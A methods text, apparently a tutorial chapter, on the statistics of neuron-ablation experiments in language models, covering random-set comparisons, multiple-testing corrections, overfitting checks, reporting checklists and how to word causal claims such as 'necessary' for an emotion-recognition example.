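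Some outcomes, such as perplexity, are continuous scores rather than right or wrong answers. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) measures perplexity on 100 examples, once with the chosen neurons off and once with matched random neurons off, and compares the two sets of values with a paired t-test. This is useful because it tests the chosen neurons directly against random ones.

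All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) notes that its own McNemar tests break this assumption because each task contributes five pairs of results, so it also counts how many whole tasks improved or got worse. In our example, if 100 speakers had supplied ten recordings each and the correlation between answers for the same speaker were 0.1, the interval for 62% would widen by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 1.4, from ±3 points to about ±4.

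The same problem may affect Cavus and colleagues' re-examination of hallucination neurons. They report p = 0.026 for a drop of 0.9 points on 500 questions, which is four or five answers. Even if the model lost five correct answers and gained none, the exact two-sided p-value would be 0.06. They presumably pooled their five runs, and if those runs shared questions, the reported p-value is too small.

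### An interval for the decline onset

Because no simple formula gives an interval for the decline onset, the researcher can resample the test questions, as Lin and colleagues did, and take the middle 95% of the resulting onsets. Each resampled set of questions has to be used for every N and for the intact model, because the real curve also uses one set of questions throughout.

In our example, nearly every draw gives onsets of 400 and 3,200, so the interval for emotion starts and ends at 400. However, the grid shows only that the onset lies between 200 and 400. With 100 questions instead of 1,000, about one draw in seven would put the onset at 200.

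Resampling the test questions also leaves out the uncertainty in the ranking. To include it, the researcher would have to resample the selection data and rank the neurons again each time.

### Correcting for several tests

If a researcher runs 20 independent tests and nothing has any effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 64%. Three corrections are common. Suppose the researcher tests five emotions separately, using 999 random sets for each, and gets these p-values:

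| Emotion | p | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Happy | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Sad | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Afraid | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Disgusted | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

With Bonferroni's correction, the limit is 5% ÷ 5 = 1%, and only "angry" passes. Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value, relaxes the limit after each success and stops at the first failure, so "angry" and "happy" pass. Both keep the chance of one or more false positives at 5% or less. Holm's method never finds fewer effects than Bonferroni's, so the main reason to prefer Bonferroni's is its simplicity.

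The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the last p-value in the list that is within its limit and accepts every result up to that point. Here it accepts all but "disgusted". The method limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results to 5%, which suits a survey of many labels, where a few errors matter less. Lin and colleagues used it for their 72 steering tests, and it removed only one of the 43 results that were significant without correction.

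Correction also raises the number of random sets needed. With k tests, Bonferroni's and Holm's methods find no significant results unless the smallest p-value is 0.05 ÷ k or less, which takes at least 20k − 1 random sets. Wilam tested 16 language elements, so at least 319 sets were needed. Wilam used 320, just enough, and the eight elements that beat every random set remained significant after Holm's correction. With 200 sets, no element could have been significant after correction.

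Testing each value of N separately multiplies the number of tests too. The simplest remedy is to choose a single main N on the selection data, as in the plan above. Another is to test the whole curve at once. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) switched off increasing numbers of attention heads and measured how closely a model's answers still agreed with people's. They fitted flexible curves to the results for two kinds of head and for random heads, then tested whether the curves differed. Such a regression should allow for the overlap between neighbouring points on a curve, since each set contains the previous one.

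A version of the random-set test avoids this difficulty by averaging accuracy over all nine values of N, once for the ranked order and once for each random order. In the example, the average is 56% for the ranked order and about 74% for a typical random one. If none of the 99 random orders has an average as low as 56%, p = 0.01 for the curve as a whole, with no correction needed for the nine values.

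### The same example with an overfitted set

Suppose the researcher had ranked the neurons on 50 recordings instead of 1,000, and the list consisted mostly of accidental matches. The curves on the selection data would look much the same as before, but the results on the test data would not:

| | Selection data, N = 400 | Test data, N = 400 | Selection data, N = 1,600 | Test data, N = 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
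| Real effect | 59% | 62% | 28% | 31% |
| Overfitted set | 58% | 80% | 26% | 77% |
| Random sets (mean) | 80% | 80.5% | 78% | 78% |

On the selection data, both ranked sets would do more damage than all 99 random sets, so both would get p = 0.01. On the test data, perhaps 38 of the 99 random sets would do at least as much damage as the overfitted set at N = 400, which gives p = 0.39. A real effect usually shrinks a little on the test data too, here by three points, and the report should give the smaller figure.

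### What a report must state

Someone with the same model should be able to repeat the test from the report alone. The table lists the details the report needs, with entries from the example.

| Item | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Model and units | 400,000 feed-forward neurons |
| Data split | 1,000 recordings for selection and 1,000 for testing, no shared speakers |
| Ranking | Signed gradient score over the whole model, with the formula for m |
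| Replacement value | Zero, repeated with each neuron's mean |
| Tokens | All, including the question |
| Values of N | Nine, from 25 to 6,400, with results for every one |
| Random sets | 99, matched by layer, with their range as well as their mean |
| Control tasks | Language identification, with a separate curve for each task if there are several |
| Scoring | Chance level, share of valid answers, some full answers |
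| Statistics | Intervals, main test, number of tests and correction |
| Stability | Overlap between repeated selections |
| Later changes | Anything the researcher decided after seeing test results |
| Scope | One model, one set of recordings, four emotions |

A causal claim also depends on assumptions that a list of settings doesn't reveal. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, searched the main text of ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Their larger audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they could not have seen one. Lin and Liu propose that authors say whether a claim is causal, name the method that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what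 would change if an assumption failed.

In the example, the researcher assumes that zero is a neutral value. To test this, they set the neurons to their mean values instead, and accuracy is 65% at N = 400 and 35% at N = 1,600. If it had stayed near 81%, the collapse would have been an effect of the zeros. The researcher also assumes that the score reflects emotion recognition rather than the ability to answer with a letter, and can check this using the share of valid answers.

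### Matching the wording to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. In about half, the wording could suggest more than the method had established. That figure is rough because language models did most of the classifying. The main figure was 53.5%, but the same model gave 41.9% when it repeated the task with a fixed prompt.

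*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends judging the evidence for each claim separately instead of giving a whole paper one score. For the example, this gives:

| Wording | Evidence it needs | Does the example support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "predict emotion" | Activations predict the label on new data | Not tested |
| "affect emotion recognition" | More damage than random sets on test data | Yes, at N = 400 |
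| "selectively affect" it | Control tasks nearly intact at the same N | Yes, from 400 to 1,600 |
| "are necessary for" it | Accuracy close to chance, valid answers, controls nearly intact | Largely, at 1,600 but not at 400 |
| "are sufficient for" it | Setting their values produces the answer | Not tested |
| "are the only source of" it | No other neurons carry the information or have the same effect | No |

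A report can fairly call a set of neurons "necessary" if it says which inputs, replacement value and set of neurons it means. Joshi and colleagues count the word among those that overstate what deactivation shows. In their view, necessity means that the answer to a particular input would have been different without these neurons, and claiming it requires a model of what stays fixed. But an experimenter can run a neural network on exactly the same input with the neurons on and off. The word applies to the set as a whole, since some of the 1,600 neurons may contribute nothing.

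Claiming that the model has lost its information about emotion would require a further test. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small models on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang then removed the direction in a model's activations that a simple classifier used to read the depth. One model lost close to a third of its accuracy, yet a newly trained classifier could still read the depth perfectly from the same layer, so the information was still there in another form. In our example, the researcher could turn the 1,600 neurons off and train a new classifier on the remaining activations. If it still recognised the emotions, these neurons would not be the only source of the information, even though the model cannot do the task without them.

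"The only source" is also the hardest wording to support because it makes a claim about every neuron outside the set. The researcher can rule out only the alternatives they have tested.

A fair report of the result would be: "Setting 1,600 of the model's 400,000 feed-forward neurons to zero lowered accuracy on 1,000 new four-option emotion questions from 81% to 31% (95% interval 28% to 34%, chance 25%). It also lowered accuracy on language identification from 90% to 87%. Setting random sets of the same size, matched by layer, to zero left accuracy on the emotion questions at 78% on average. As a group, the 1,600 neurons are necessary for most of the model's ability to answer such questions, but others may be necessary too."
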